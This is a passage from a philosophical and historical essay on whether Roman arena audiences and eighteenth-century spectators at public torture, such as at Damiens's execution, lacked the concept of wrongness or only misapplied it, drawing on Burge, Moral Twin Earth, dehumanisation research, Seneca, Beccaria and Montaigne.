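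More evidence could decide between the two translations. Marcus might say that it was *iniustum* to cheat a foreign merchant, or to flog a slave for something another slave did. Neither victim is a free citizen, so the narrow translation would make these statements false. Or he might hear Seneca call the midday killings murder and argue back as if they disagreed. Either would be a reason to translate the word simply as "unjust" and conclude that he was wrong about the robber. If he used the word only about the treatment of citizens in good standing, and reacted to Seneca as he would to a foreigner who had misused a Latin word, the narrow translation would be better.

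### Burge on incomplete understanding

Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He knows that he has it in his wrists and fingers, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He then tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he believes the doctor and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

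Burge concludes that the man had a false belief about arthritis all along, although his mistake was about what arthritis is and he could have corrected it with a dictionary. Burge then imagines the man with exactly the same body and sensations, but in a community where doctors and everyone else also use the word "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. In that community, he has no beliefs about arthritis. He is thinking about a broader category of disease, and he may be right that he has it in his thigh. Since only the community differs, Burge infers that a person's community helps determine which concepts he has.

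A person can misunderstand a word only so much and still have the concept it expresses. Burge says that if someone thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink, we should not conclude that he believes he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. But the man with the sore thigh shows that someone can have a concept without fully understanding it. Timothy Williamson goes further, arguing that a competent speaker can reject any supposed conceptual truth. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau include a poor grasp of wrongness in their list of four kinds of deficiency, but if Burge is right, it is no reason to say that a person lacks the concept.

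Marcus has many true beliefs about injustice and misapplies the word badly once, much as the patient does with "arthritis". But the patient had doctors and dictionaries to correct him. Suppose nearly everyone around Marcus, including the jurists, thought that nothing done to a condemned man could be *iniustum*. He would then be more like the man in Burge's altered example, whose community uses "arthritis" more broadly and who makes no mistake. So Burge's argument supports well the claim that an eccentric individual shares our concept, but it supports the same claim about a whole society much more weakly.

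Burge later argued, in *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986), that a person can sensibly doubt a definition that everyone in his community accepts, including the experts. He imagines someone who suspects that sofas are works of art or religious objects, not furniture for sitting on. This person is still thinking about sofas, although he rejects the accepted definition. If that is possible, general agreement about how to use a word does not settle what concept it expresses.

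Sayre-McCord's theory of moral words in *'Good' On Twin Earth* (1997) would explain how a whole society could misapply one. People used the word "water" for H2O long before they knew any chemistry, and their mistaken theories about water did not change what they were talking about. Sayre-McCord thinks that moral words similarly refer to "moral kinds", and that people's beliefs do not determine what belongs to such a kind. On this theory, we find out what a moral kind includes through better moral theory rather than science. Marcus uses *iniustum* in response to bribes and thefts that really are unjust. If he uses the word for whatever morally important feature these acts share, and the robber's death has that feature too, then the word also applies to the robber's death, even if no Roman had noticed.

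How Marcus responds to correction is therefore important evidence. If he thinks he might learn something about injustice from a philosopher's argument about the robber, he is like the patient at the doctor's. If he says he only ever meant the word to cover citizens, he probably has a narrower concept.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a case that bears on whether people who use a moral word differently have different concepts. It adapts Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The people there call it "water". If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local says "No, it isn't", they are not really disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids.

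*Moral Kombat* (Elliott and Isserow 2024) describes Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" much as we do. They use these words to reason about people's well-being, and they normally act on their judgements and give them great weight in deciding what to do. But their moral theory differs from ours. Ours might be mainly consequentialist, so that we judge acts by their results, while theirs is closer to deontology, which gives more weight to duties that hold even when breaking them would have better results. Someone from Earth might then say that giving to charity is obligatory, while someone from Moral Twin Earth says that it is not.

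This looks to most people like a real disagreement, unlike the one about water. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the moral words have the same meaning on both planets. This is a problem for philosophers who think a moral word's meaning depends on what a community applies it to, or on the community's moral theory. *The Hare-Horgan-Timmons argument against descriptivism* points out that Hare made a similar argument forty years earlier with his missionary example. If the argument works, a historian cannot infer that the Romans had a different concept of injustice just because they applied their word to different things.

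The intuition depends on the two planets being alike in other ways. Elliott and Isserow change the story so that people on the other planet call an action "right" only if it involves strenuous exercise, and say that regularly doing what is "obligatory" promotes fat loss. These people seem to be talking about exercise, and the dispute seems to be only about words. Marcus feels guilt, blames people and complains about bribery, so he is much more like the people in the original story.

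Elliott and Isserow reply to Horgan and Timmons that people can disagree even if they mean different things by their words. They imagine a visitor who seems to say that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, but in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". He and his horrified listener have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because he thinks it permissible to torture anything that can speak and she thinks it wrong to torture any conscious being. The dispute about charity is similar. The person from Earth thinks there are especially weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity, and the other person denies this. They can disagree in this way even if neither has the other's concept of obligation.

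A modern critic could therefore disagree with Marcus even if *iniustum* had the narrow meaning. The critic thinks there is a weighty reason not to kill the robber for show, and Marcus thinks there is none. But if Elliott and Isserow are right, their disagreement doesn't prove that the critic and Marcus share a concept.

Elliott and Isserow's account of what it is to have a concept gives more support to the view that Marcus had the concept he needed to judge the robber's death unjust. They take having a concept to be the ability to entertain thoughts that involve it, which means being able to tell situations where it applies from situations where it does not. A person can do this without having a word for the concept. They also argue that anyone who understands one moral theory can understand others that relate the same elements in different ways. To form the wider concept of injustice, Marcus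 would only have to drop a restriction on who can suffer it. So even if his word had the narrow meaning, he could probably understand the suggestion that the robber's death was unjust, and reject it. To show that he lacked the wider concept, we would need evidence that he could not follow the suggestion, not just that he found it ridiculous.

### Signs of competence in the historical record

Historians cannot question real Romans as a philosopher can question Marcus. But speeches, letters, laws and court records sometimes contain the kinds of evidence that would matter in his case. Four signs are especially useful:

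- **Correct use in other cases.** People who condemn bribery, betrayal or the killing of a neighbour, and who feel guilt or blame others for such things, very probably have some moral concepts. The evidence is stronger if they sometimes use the same words about outsiders, because that counts against a narrow translation.
- **Giving reasons.** A defender of cruelty who appeals to desert, safety or the good of the victim treats the act as something that needs justifying. His reasons may be false, or he may not believe them himself, but in offering them he shows that he knows what sort of thing counts as a moral reason.
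- **Recognising objections.** Someone who answers a critic, or changes his position under pressure, has understood what the critic is saying. This is good evidence that he has the concept in dispute, though he may only be repeating a stock reply.
- **Hiding or excusing the act.** People who conceal what they do, describe it in softer words or blame someone else for it may suspect that it is wrong. They may also just fear punishment or bad publicity, so concealment is better evidence when they had nothing to fear, for instance when they made excuses in a private diary.

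## Roman arena audiences and the question of who counted as a person

Marcus, the invented Roman, thought nothing counted against killing a robber at the midday show. Real spectators left almost no record of their reasons, so historians have to work from what audiences watched, who the victims were and what a few educated writers thought of the shows. The kind of show matters too, because an excuse for watching a duel between professionals does not cover the killing of an unarmed prisoner.

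### What the audiences watched

In *The Lure of the Arena*, Fagan (2011) pieces together the usual order of a day at the arena from scattered texts and inscriptions, though he doubts that any day was typical. Exotic animals appeared in the morning, and hunters usually killed them. At midday the organisers executed criminals by exposing them to beasts, burning them alive, forcing them to fight one another or butchering them unarmed. They sometimes staged an execution as a myth, as when a convict playing Icarus fell from the top of a tower. Trained gladiators fought in pairs later in the day, as the main event.

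Gladiators had about a nine in ten chance of surviving each appearance, according to Curry (2021) in *Two gladiators enter—only one leaves alive, right?*, which is much better than most films suggest. The art historian Katherine Welch told him that ten pairs would produce one death, possibly two, or 5 to 10 per cent of the fighters. Training a gladiator took years of investment, and a sponsor who got one killed had to pay the owner the full price. In some inscriptions, organisers promised fights "without reprieve", which they would hardly have advertised if every fight ended in death.

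These estimates are rough because they depend heavily on tombstones and scratched records of wins and losses, and a man who died in his first fight was less likely than a veteran to get a tombstone. The death rate probably also varied between towns and centuries. By contrast, the midday killings that Seneca saw were meant to leave no survivors.

Coleman says that, as far as anyone can tell, most amphitheatres were used only a few days a year. Rome could have far more days of shows. The historian Cassius Dio wrote that the emperor Trajan gave shows on 123 days, in which 10,000 gladiators fought and about 11,000 animals died. Augustus recorded that about 10,000 men fought in the eight gladiatorial shows he gave. Both passages are in Bates College's *Primary Sources for Gladiatorial Games*, and both give the number of men who fought, not the number who died. Dio also warned, when he described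 Julius Caesar's games, that people regularly exaggerated such figures to boast.

Keith Hopkins and Mary Beard, in *The Colosseum* (2005), tentatively estimate that about 8,000 people a year died in the empire's arenas. They had to guess how many arenas there were, how often each held a show and how many people died per show, so the true number could be far from theirs.

Some gladiators had volunteered, and most would leave the arena alive, so a man who went only to see them fight could say that he was watching a dangerous sport, as a boxing fan might today. If he was right, the fixed point about recreational slaughter did not clearly apply to what he watched. He could not say this about the midday executions, so they are the better test of what audiences believed.

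### The standing of the people who died

Gladiators were slaves, or free men who had sworn to submit to the owner of their troop as slaves did. Under Roman law they suffered *infamia*, a loss of civic honour that Coleman translates literally as "unspeakableness". They could never have *dignitas*, the standing a respectable Roman had in his own eyes and those of his peers. According to Curry, they ranked with prostitutes, pimps and actors, and the law treated them as property. Coleman told Curry that this low status is fundamental to understanding how Romans could sit and watch.

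But someone can have low standing and still count as a person. Actors also suffered *infamia*, and nobody seems to have doubted that they were human beings. One gladiator's tombstone in France records that he died at 25 with nine victories and that his wife paid for the stone "for her wonderful spouse". Admirers in Pompeii scratched compliments to their favourite gladiators on the walls. The biographer Suetonius reports that in one of Caesar's shows in the Forum, a former senator fought a man from a distinguished family. No one in the audience could have thought that these two were less than human.

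The evidence of exclusion is stronger for convicts. Fagan quotes an inscription from Beneventum, in southern Italy, that commemorates a four-day show featuring four wild animals, sixteen bears, four *noxii* and some herbivores. *Noxii* usually means condemned criminals, and if it does here, the inscription lists four people among the animals. Fagan allows that the word might mean "dangerous animals". Even on the usual reading, a sponsor advertising his generosity would list whatever he had paid for, much as a ship's records may list passengers along with cargo.

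A late Roman nobleman, Symmachus, had twenty-nine Saxon prisoners ready for games in honour of his young son. They killed one another on the first day. Coleman notes that Symmachus wrote about his own attempt to bear the disappointment. He knew that the Saxons had chosen to die rather than fight for a crowd, which only people do, but he still thought of their deaths mainly as a loss to the games.

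### Harm to victims and harm to spectators

Roman writers who objected to the shows had different reasons, and only some of these imply that the victims mattered. In his seventh letter, Seneca grants an imagined opponent that a robber deserved his punishment, then asks what crime the spectator has committed "that you should deserve to sit and see this show". Seneca is advising a friend to avoid crowds, and he mainly complains about what happens to the spectators. He says he comes home greedier, more ambitious and "even more cruel and inhuman".

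*Making sense of atrocities*, an essay on violence in history, accepts that the letter treats cruelty obliquely but argues that Seneca was moved by the victims' pain. Some of his language supports this, since he calls the killings murder and says that the organisers throw men to the lions in the morning and "to the spectators" at noon. But the letter's argument does not depend on concern for the robber. Immanuel Kant later held that cruelty to animals is wrong because it hardens people towards one another, although he thought we owe nothing to the animals themselves. A Roman could likewise have objected to the arena because it hardened the spectators, while believing that he owed the victims nothing.

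The English translation also makes the letter seem more explicit than it is. There, Seneca hopes for a rest from the slaughter of "fellow-men", but the Latin mentions only human blood. The translator added "fellow", so the word should not count as evidence that Romans saw the victims as fellow persons.

Seneca provides better evidence in a later letter, *On the Usefulness of Basic Principles*, where he complains that man, who ought to be sacred to man, is now "slaughtered for jest and sport", and that people find it satisfying to watch a man become a corpse. He wrote this in the 60s CE, while the games were thriving, and it is very close to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's fixed point about recreational slaughter. In *On the Shortness of Life*, he attacks the general Pompey for finding a new way to kill human beings by making criminals fight elephants. He calls the criminals wretched and doesn't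 say whether they deserved it.

Coleman finds no moral criticism of the arena among upper-class Romans and says their main worry was that the crowd's excitement would infect a wise man. That fits Seneca's seventh letter, but these other passages are moral criticism on behalf of the victims. Seneca was a Stoic who thought philosophy should give us fellow-feeling with everyone, so he does not represent the ordinary spectator. His writing does show that an educated Roman could state the objection in Latin and expect his reader to understand it.

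In the same letter, Seneca blames his contemporaries' vices, including their enjoyment of the killing, on a "deep-seated belief in wrong ideas" and says that they must learn what is good and what is evil. This is closer to the error diagnosis than to the incompetence diagnosis, though Seneca was not choosing between them. He thought that most people were badly mistaken about nearly everything of value, including money and food.

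Cicero, writing about a century earlier, thought watching the games could improve a man. In the *Tusculan Disputations*, while discussing how to bear pain, he reports that some people consider gladiatorial shows cruel and inhuman, and he is inclined to agree about the shows of his own day. But he says that when condemned criminals fought, no sight better trained spectators to withstand pain and death. So the games had critics before Seneca, and the word they used, *crudele*, normally describes how someone treats a victim. In reply, Cicero mentions the fighters' guilt and the benefit to the audience.

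Cicero's argument also depends on what gladiators were like. He calls them ruined men or barbarians, but notes that even an average one does not groan, change his expression or draw back his neck from the final blow. He reasons that if such people can learn this, a man born to glory can too. The comparison works only if gladiators feel pain and fear disgrace much as other people do. So although Cicero had a low opinion of gladiators, he assumed they had human minds.

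In the *Confessions*, Augustine tells how friends dragged Alypius, a law student, to the games. He writes that Alypius suffered a deeper wound in his soul than the fallen fighter suffered in his body, but he never tells us who the fighter was or whether he lived. Augustine calls the shows cruel and murderous, so he did not think the killing was acceptable, but the lesson he draws concerns only Alypius. Fagan suspects that Augustine drew on his own experience, because Augustine admits elsewhere that he too once sat among the spectators "and raged".

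### The crowd that pitied elephants

In 55 BCE Pompey opened Rome's first permanent theatre with days of plays, fights and animal hunts. Cicero described them in a letter to a friend, which Latinitium prints in Latin and English. He asks what pleasure a man of refinement can take when a powerful beast tears a weak man apart, or when a hunting spear goes through a splendid animal. He gives the man and the animal equal space, and his complaint is mostly about taste.

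The elephants came on the last day. Cicero says the crowd was astonished but took no pleasure in them. Instead, it felt a certain compassion and came to think that the elephant "has something in common with mankind". The Latin word for "something in common" is *societas*, which can mean partnership or fellowship.

Bates College has collected the details that later writers added. Pliny the Elder wrote that the elephants seemed to beg for mercy, and that the spectators burst into tears, stood up and cursed Pompey. Dio reported a story that the elephants were protesting against a broken oath, because their drivers had sworn before leaving Africa that the elephants would not be harmed, but he did not know whether it was true. Pliny was born after the event, and Dio wrote more than two centuries after it. Cicero was in Rome at the time, but he spent those days defending a client in court and may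 not have seen the elephants.

The crowd supposedly pitied the elephants because they had something in common with humankind. That is a much better reason to pity a man. Pliny says the men in the arena with the elephants were Gaetulians from North Africa, Dio says they were heavily armed, and Seneca says they were criminals. None of these writers reports that the crowd pitied the men.

One explanation is that the spectators thought the men deserved to be there, or did not care about foreigners. Another is that people pity those who visibly plead for mercy. The elephants seemed to plead and wail, whereas a good gladiator trained himself not to. The crowd may have been reacting to what it saw without applying any principle about who matters.

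Line (2022) notes in *The elephants who appealed to the gods* that this is the only known case in which a Roman crowd openly took the animals' side. We can't infer from one afternoon what arena audiences usually felt. But if the reports are even roughly right, ordinary Romans could pity animals they had come to see killed, blame the man responsible, and understand that someone could break faith with an elephant. They could evidently apply their moral concepts to more than respectable citizens.

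### What survives from ordinary spectators

Nobody who sat in the upper rows left an account of why he thought the killing was acceptable. The closest we have to direct testimony is writing on walls. Fagan describes a painted advertisement at Pompeii that names the gladiators and gives their past records. Someone later added the results in a different hand. This person cared who won, but we cannot tell whether he thought the losers' deaths needed any justification.

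Other evidence is second-hand. Dio reports that people blamed Caesar for the number of men killed at his games in 46 BCE, though they complained even more about the expense. Tacitus says that the emperor's son Drusus alarmed the common people by taking too much pleasure in blood at a gladiatorial show, even though the blood was "cheap". They may simply have feared what he would do in power, but they still seem to have thought that there was a wrong way to enjoy the games.

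The fullest defence of the crowd's tastes comes from a fictional character, a rag dealer called Echion in Petronius's first-century novel, the *Satyricon*. Echion looks forward to a show with "the best steel, no running away" and the butchery in the middle, where everyone can see it. But in the same speech he discusses a slave whose master has sent him to the beasts for sleeping with the master's wife. Echion asks what the slave did wrong, since he was forced to do it, and thinks the wife deserved the punishment more.

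Echion wants to see blood, but he also thinks that a slave can be sent to the arena unjustly. He could not make this complaint if he lacked the concept of undeserved suffering, or could apply it only to free citizens. Petronius was a courtier making fun of people like Echion, so the passage is weak evidence of what real spectators said. It does show that Petronius expected readers to find it natural for one person to hold both views.

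### Did audiences think the victims were not persons?

Scope restriction is an attractive explanation of the games because it lets us say that Romans accepted the rule against killing for fun but made an exception. A spectator could make different exceptions for a robber. He might think the robber was not a person, that is, not a being who thinks, suffers and answers for what he does. Or he might accept that the robber was a person but think his death did not matter.

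Little evidence suggests that spectators generally thought the people in the arena were not persons. Seneca has them argue that a robber deserved to die, and only someone responsible for his actions can deserve punishment. The crowd also jeers at fighters for cowardice. Cicero admires gladiators' discipline, a character in Petronius asks whether a condemned slave was guilty, and wives put up tombstones for gladiators. The contrary evidence is an inscription from Beneventum, which may not be about people.

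The other exception fits the evidence much better. Line describes the victims as representing groups outside the Roman order: criminals who had rejected its rules, barbarians captured in war, slaves and wild animals. Tacitus's phrase about cheap blood suggests the same attitude, and calling blood cheap doesn't deny that it is human.

A spectator who made this exception may or may not have denied the fixed point, depending on what "fellow person" means. If it means any other person, then someone who knows that a captive is a person and sees nothing at all wrong with killing him for fun has denied the fixed point. If it means someone whom the speaker's community protects, he has not. But on this second reading, the fixed point is little more than the claim that it is wrong to slaughter people whom it is wrong to slaughter, which any society could accept, whatever it did to outsiders. Cuneo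 and Shafer-Landau therefore need the first reading, and they treat someone who thinks that nothing done to a conquered enemy can be wrong as confused about wrongness.

How many spectators this applies to depends on who was being killed. A spectator who thought that a robber deserved to die could say that the killing was a punishment and so not purely recreational. If the victim was a volunteer gladiator, he could say that the man had accepted the risk. Neither excuse works for a prisoner of war who had committed no crime and had not volunteered, and Dio says that captives took part in all Caesar's contests in 46 BCE. A spectator might have said that an enemy who loses a war has forfeited his life. That is a bad reason, but a recognisably moral one. A spectator who thought that no reason was needed did deny the fixed point, and we would most expect to find such people among those who watched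 captives die.

A Roman spectator who saw nothing wrong with killing a captive may still have had the concept of wrongness. By the standard Elliott and Isserow suggest, he had it if he could understand the claim that killing the captive was wrong. Romans who believed that elephants might complain of a broken oath could probably have understood that claim.

### How crowds affect the people in them

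Attendance at the games is weaker evidence of what spectators believed than it seems, because people behave differently in crowds. Fagan argues that historians rely too heavily on what was peculiar to Rome, such as its politics and religion, to explain the games. People in many other societies have gathered to watch others suffer, so he thinks part of the explanation must lie in human psychology. He still considers culture important, because it determines which spectacles people consider acceptable and how they interpret them.

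Hopkins, whom Fagan quotes, suggested two ways this could have worked. A crowd relieves its members of responsibility, and some spectators identify more readily with the winner than with the person he is hurting. Neither requires a spectator to believe anything about the loser's worth. Alypius may be an example of the first, if we can trust the story.

So a full amphitheatre of 50,000 people does not show that every spectator denied that killing for fun is wrong. Crowd psychology explains the organisers' behaviour less well, because they bought the prisoners, planned the executions and advertised the awnings weeks in advance, with plenty of time to think. They are more likely to have had a settled belief that the killing was permissible, though many also had an election to win or an office that required them to pay for games.

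### Dehumanisation and its critics

Psychologists debate a related question about living people. According to the dehumanisation hypothesis, people find it easier to harm others whom they see as less than human. In one test, Nour Kteily and colleagues (2015) showed people a drawing of an ape changing by stages into an upright human, and asked them to place various groups on it, from 0 to 100. American participants put Americans at about 91 on average and Muslims at about 78. Those who gave Muslims or Arabs lower ratings tended to support harsher treatment of them.

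Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham argued in 2017 that the hypothesis is true of only some violence. In *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they describe instrumental violence as harm done for some further purpose, such as shooting someone to take his money. The attacker does not particularly want the victim to suffer, whereas in moral violence he does, because he thinks the victim deserves it.

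Five experiments examined how seeing victims as less human relates to support for harming them. In surveys, people who attributed less thought and feeling to the victims were more likely to support sweatshop labour, experiments on animals and drone strikes that kill civilians. They were not more likely to support capital punishment, killing in war or drone strikes that kill terrorists. In other experiments, participants read about strangers and said whether they would be willing to harm them. Dehumanising descriptions made participants more willing to harm a stranger for money, but no more willing to harm him because he had behaved immorally. Participants who imagined hurting a stranger for money also came to see him as less human, unprompted, while those who imagined punishing him for immoral behaviour did not.

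Rai and his colleagues infer that people who punish want a victim who can suffer and understand why. They also found some sign that people attribute more humanity to a victim in order to punish him, but Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims’ Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All* calls the evidence inconclusive on whether humanising victims increases moral violence. The finding that dehumanising victims did not increase moral violence is better supported.

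The midday executions look like moral violence on the part of spectators who defended the robber's execution. A spectator who wanted to see a murderer get what he deserved did not need to think of him as an animal, and doing so would have defeated the purpose. But many people came for entertainment. Their violence was instrumental in one way, since the death was a means to enjoyment, but it was also the thing they enjoyed. Rai and his colleagues did not test cruelty for fun, and their two categories, moral and instrumental violence, do not cover it well.

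The philosopher Kate Manne argues in *Humanism: A Critique* (2016), and later in *Down Girl*, that recognising someone's humanity does not protect them from cruelty. Only a person can be a rival, a traitor or an insubordinate servant, so seeing someone as a person makes it possible to resent him. People who humiliate their victims also seem to assume that the victims have a sense of dignity to injure. The psychologist Harriet Over makes similar points in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021). She adds that people compare friends as well as enemies to animals, and that propagandists often accuse their targets of distinctively human faults, such as treachery.

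Experiments by Florence Enock, Over and colleagues (2021) support this. Earlier researchers had found that people attribute more of the traits considered human to their own group than to outsiders. Enock and her colleagues noticed that most of the traits in these studies were good. When they added bad traits that are just as human, such as spite and arrogance, participants attributed more of those to the outsiders. Participants seem to have disliked the outsiders without denying that they were human.

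Defenders of the hypothesis reply that some killers say outright that their victims are not human, as some participants in the genocides in Rwanda and Darfur did. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith also replies to Manne that people who dehumanise others see them as human and subhuman at the same time, which is why they find them monstrous and frightening. If he is right, evidence that killers treat their victims as human doesn't show that they don't dehumanise them. His theory could accommodate a Roman who counted convicts among the bears and also thought that they deserved to die. But the theory is hard to refute because it fits both attitudes, and even if it is true, such a Roman still recognised that the convicts were people.

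Alexander Landry and colleagues (2022) analysed the words Nazi propagandists used about the minds of Jews between 1927 and 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, the propagandists attributed less and less capacity for feeling to Jews. After the killing began, they attributed more planning and intention to them. Both sides can claim some support from this, because the propagandists denied one part of human mental life and exaggerated another. No similar study of arena audiences is possible, because so few texts by or for them survive.

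### What experiments on living people can show about Romans

Fagan thinks we should assume Romans shared our basic mental processes unless someone demonstrates otherwise. This is reasonable for very general processes, such as the tendency to take cues from the people around us. It is less safe for the findings of experiments on dehumanisation, most of whose participants grew up being told that all human beings have rights. The participants also answered questions or imagined harm, without anyone being hurt.

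The experiments can make an explanation more or less plausible. For example, Rai and his colleagues give us further reason to doubt an inference that was never safe, that someone who cheers an execution must think the victim less than human. But the experiments cannot show what a particular audience believed about a particular prisoner. For that we need Roman evidence, and most of it suggests that audiences believed the victims were guilty or of low worth.

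The difference in upbringing may matter even more. Rai and his colleagues think that dehumanising a victim helps people to do what they consider unethical. A modern participant may need to see a stranger as having less of a mind before contemplating hurting him for money. A Roman who had gone to the games since childhood, and had never heard anyone object to them, might have had no reluctance to overcome. If historians found signs that spectators tried to think of the victims as animals, that would suggest the spectators felt something was wrong with killing people for sport, and so had the concept they supposedly lacked.

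## Spectators at public torture and the belief that suffering was deserved

Historians know far more about what people thought at European executions than at Roman games, because officials, journalists, diarists and lawyers wrote about the executions. Among the best recorded is that of Damiens in 1757.

### What happened at the Place de Grève

Damiens had given Louis XV only a slight knife wound, but French law treated an attack on the king as parricide, the killing of a father. The judges' precedent was the 1610 execution in Paris of François Ravaillac, who had murdered Henri IV. According to Executed Today (2008), a website on the history of executions, nobody had suffered this penalty since, so the people in the square on 28 March could not have grown used to it the way Romans grew used to the games.

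An officer of the watch named Bouton described the botched execution of Damiens. The executioner had to twist his pincers two or three times in the same spot to tear the flesh. Four horses could not pull Damiens apart, and neither could six. The executioner asked the clerk of the court, Le Breton, to find out whether the judges wanted him to cut the body, but Le Breton ordered him to keep trying. One horse fell. After more failed attempts, the executioners cut Damiens almost to the bone with knives so that the horses could finish.

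Witnesses also recorded some pity. Damiens asked his confessors to kiss him. Bouton says the parish priest of St Paul's did not dare, but a Monsieur de Marsilly slipped under one of the ropes and kissed Damiens on the forehead. The *Gazette d'Amsterdam* reported that the old priest's efforts to console Damiens edified all the spectators. Its writer evidently expected readers to admire kindness to a man in agony, even one who had tried to kill a king.

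The adventurer Giacomo Casanova had rented a window for himself and some friends. In a passage of his memoirs printed by Cabinet (2012), he says he had to look away when Damiens shrieked "with only half his body left". Two women in his party kept watching and told him they could feel no pity for such a monster because they loved the king so well. Casanova says he had to pretend to believe them. He wrote this decades later, as part of a bawdy story about what one of his friends was doing to one of the women at the window. But if the women did say this, they thought their lack of pity needed explaining, and they explained it by what Damiens had done.

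Madame du Hausset, who served the king's mistress, tells a similar story in her memoirs. A rich financier's wife hired places at a window and played cards until the execution began. The king was disgusted when he heard, though Du Hausset had been told that this woman and others went to show their attachment to him. CHNM's *Letter from a Gentleman in Paris to His Friend in London* describes a London pamphlet of the same year that reports general hostility to Damiens and an outpouring of sympathy for Louis. In that atmosphere, people had a reason to look pitiless even if they felt pity.

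### Torture before and after a verdict

Damiens was punished after the court had found him guilty, but courts also used judicial torture, which meant hurting a suspect to make him confess. *L'humanisation de la justice criminelle dans la France des Lumières* (Mosakowski and Ślęzak, 2015) describes torture as the main method of investigation under the ordinance of 1670, which regulated France's criminal courts. According to Farrer, a nineteenth-century translator of the reformer Cesare Beccaria, courts in Lombardy, where Beccaria lived, tortured suspects to get a confession, criminals to get the names of accomplices, and some condemned people again before killing them.

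These purposes could overlap. After Damiens's hand was burned on the scaffold, the clerks again urged him to name his accomplices, according to their record in World History Commons. He said he had none.

A defender of punishment can say that a criminal deserves to suffer, but not that a suspect does, because the court does not yet know whether the suspect has done anything. Beccaria made this argument in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764; chapter reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Cesare Beccaria says that torture is cruel and barbaric*). He argued that no one is a criminal until a court finds him guilty, so only the "right of power" could entitle a judge to punish him while his guilt is in doubt. Beccaria also argued that torture is a bad way to find the truth. The strong would hold out and the weak would say whatever the torturer wanted to hear, as the historian Lynn Hunt summarised him in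 a talk reported by the Harvard Gazette (2008).

Defenders of judicial torture had to argue that it was necessary rather than deserved. In much of Europe, a court needed two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a capital crime, and secret crimes seldom had two eyewitnesses. A judge could think it terrible to torture a man who might be innocent and still think it worse to let murderers go free. French legal commentators of the period differed in how much distaste for torture they expressed, according to a survey on the history blog rodama1789 (2019). Someone who finds a practice distasteful but defends it as necessary is treating the pain as something bad.

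### Beccaria and Muyart de Vouglans

The Paris lawyer Pierre-François Muyart de Vouglans published a refutation of Beccaria in 1767. He was a devout Catholic who wrote standard works on French criminal law, and rodama1789 (2019), in *Muyart de Vouglans and his "Anti-Beccaria"*, translates some of his arguments. He offers four main reasons for cruel punishments:

- **Desert.** The criminal has broken God's law, and his victim is owed vengeance. Muyart thought life imprisonment with hard labour, which Beccaria preferred to death, gave victims too little of it.
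- **Deterrence.** Frightening punishments keep other people from crime.
- **The sovereign's authority.** God gives the king the right to punish, and a criminal shows contempt for the law as well as harming his victim. Punishment must therefore "avenge contempt for its authority".
- **Penance.** Muyart saw crime as a form of sin. Porret (2000), in *Atténuer le mal de l'infamie*, explains that he expected punishment of body and soul to help restore the sinner's moral perfection.

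The court used all four ideas in sentencing Damiens. It ordered him to ask forgiveness of God, the king and justice before he went to the scaffold, and confessors stayed with him almost to the end. A believer who thought an hour of agony might save a man from an eternity of it could even see the torture as in the man's interest.

Muyart's argument about deterrence relied on the spectators' sympathy. Beccaria had written that a punishment should make the strongest impression on people's minds while being the least cruel to the criminal's body. Muyart replied that each of us identifies with what happens to another person and has a natural horror of pain, so courts should prefer "the punishment which is cruellest for the body of the condemned". If the spectators felt nothing for the man on the scaffold, his pain could not frighten them in the way Muyart wanted.

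Much of this dispute was factual. Muyart thought that extreme pain deterred crime and cited the experience of all centuries, whereas Beccaria denied that executions left a lasting impression. Neither had statistics that could settle the question. They also disagreed morally. Beccaria measured the seriousness of a crime by the damage to society, while Muyart wanted courts to consider the criminal's intention, the victim's rank and the offence to God. Each understood the other well enough to list the claims he rejected and answer them.

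Beccaria accepted some uses of suffering as a warning. He conceded that a lifetime of penal slavery might involve more total misery than an execution, and he thought it an advantage that the sight of it frightened onlookers more than it hurt the prisoner. Muyart could recognise excess in the system he defended. In 1766 he and seven other lawyers signed a legal opinion for young men accused of sacrilege along with the chevalier de La Barre, and Porret shows that he also opposed some punishments that left people in lasting disgrace. It is hard to find a moral concept that Beccaria had and Muyart lacked, though Muyart's interest in the technical details of executions suggests that pain troubled him less.

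### Montaigne's earlier dissent

People had objected to these punishments long before Beccaria. In his essay "On Cruelty", first published in 1580, Michel de Montaigne wrote that any punishment beyond simple death seemed to him pure cruelty, even when a court ordered it. During the French wars of religion, he had seen people invent new tortures, without hatred or profit, just to enjoy watching a man die in anguish. He called this the furthest point cruelty could reach, and quoted Seneca's complaint about men who kill only to watch.

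Montaigne, a Catholic magistrate, answered the argument from penance from Christian premises. He said that Christians should want to send a soul to God in a good state, and that unbearable torment drives people to despair. His argument was about what torture does to a sinner, and someone who shared Muyart's religion could have accepted it without learning a new moral concept.

Montaigne also suggested, as a compromise, that courts could frighten the public by mutilating criminals' bodies after death. In Rome in 1581, he had watched an executioner strangle a famous robber, Catena, and then cut up the corpse. The crowd showed no emotion at the strangling but cried out at every blow to the body. He concluded from this that the sight would deter people even though the dead man felt nothing.

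The Church's censors in Rome examined the *Essays* that year and listed Montaigne's remark about simple death among the passages they questioned. So people in authority knew of the objection almost two centuries before Damiens died. Montaigne was an unusually independent writer, and his essay does not show that many people agreed with him, but it makes it hard to claim that nobody in this culture could have had the thought.

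### Why public torture declined

Michel Foucault opened *Discipline and Punish* (1975) with the execution of Damiens. He read such executions as political rituals. In his view, a crime injured the king, whose will was law, and the execution restored the king's power by displaying it on the criminal's body. He cited Muyart's remarks on vengeance as evidence. He thought later reformers mainly wanted punishment to work more regularly and reach further into people's lives, and he distrusted their talk of humanity. If he was right, Europe could have given up public torture without becoming morally wiser.

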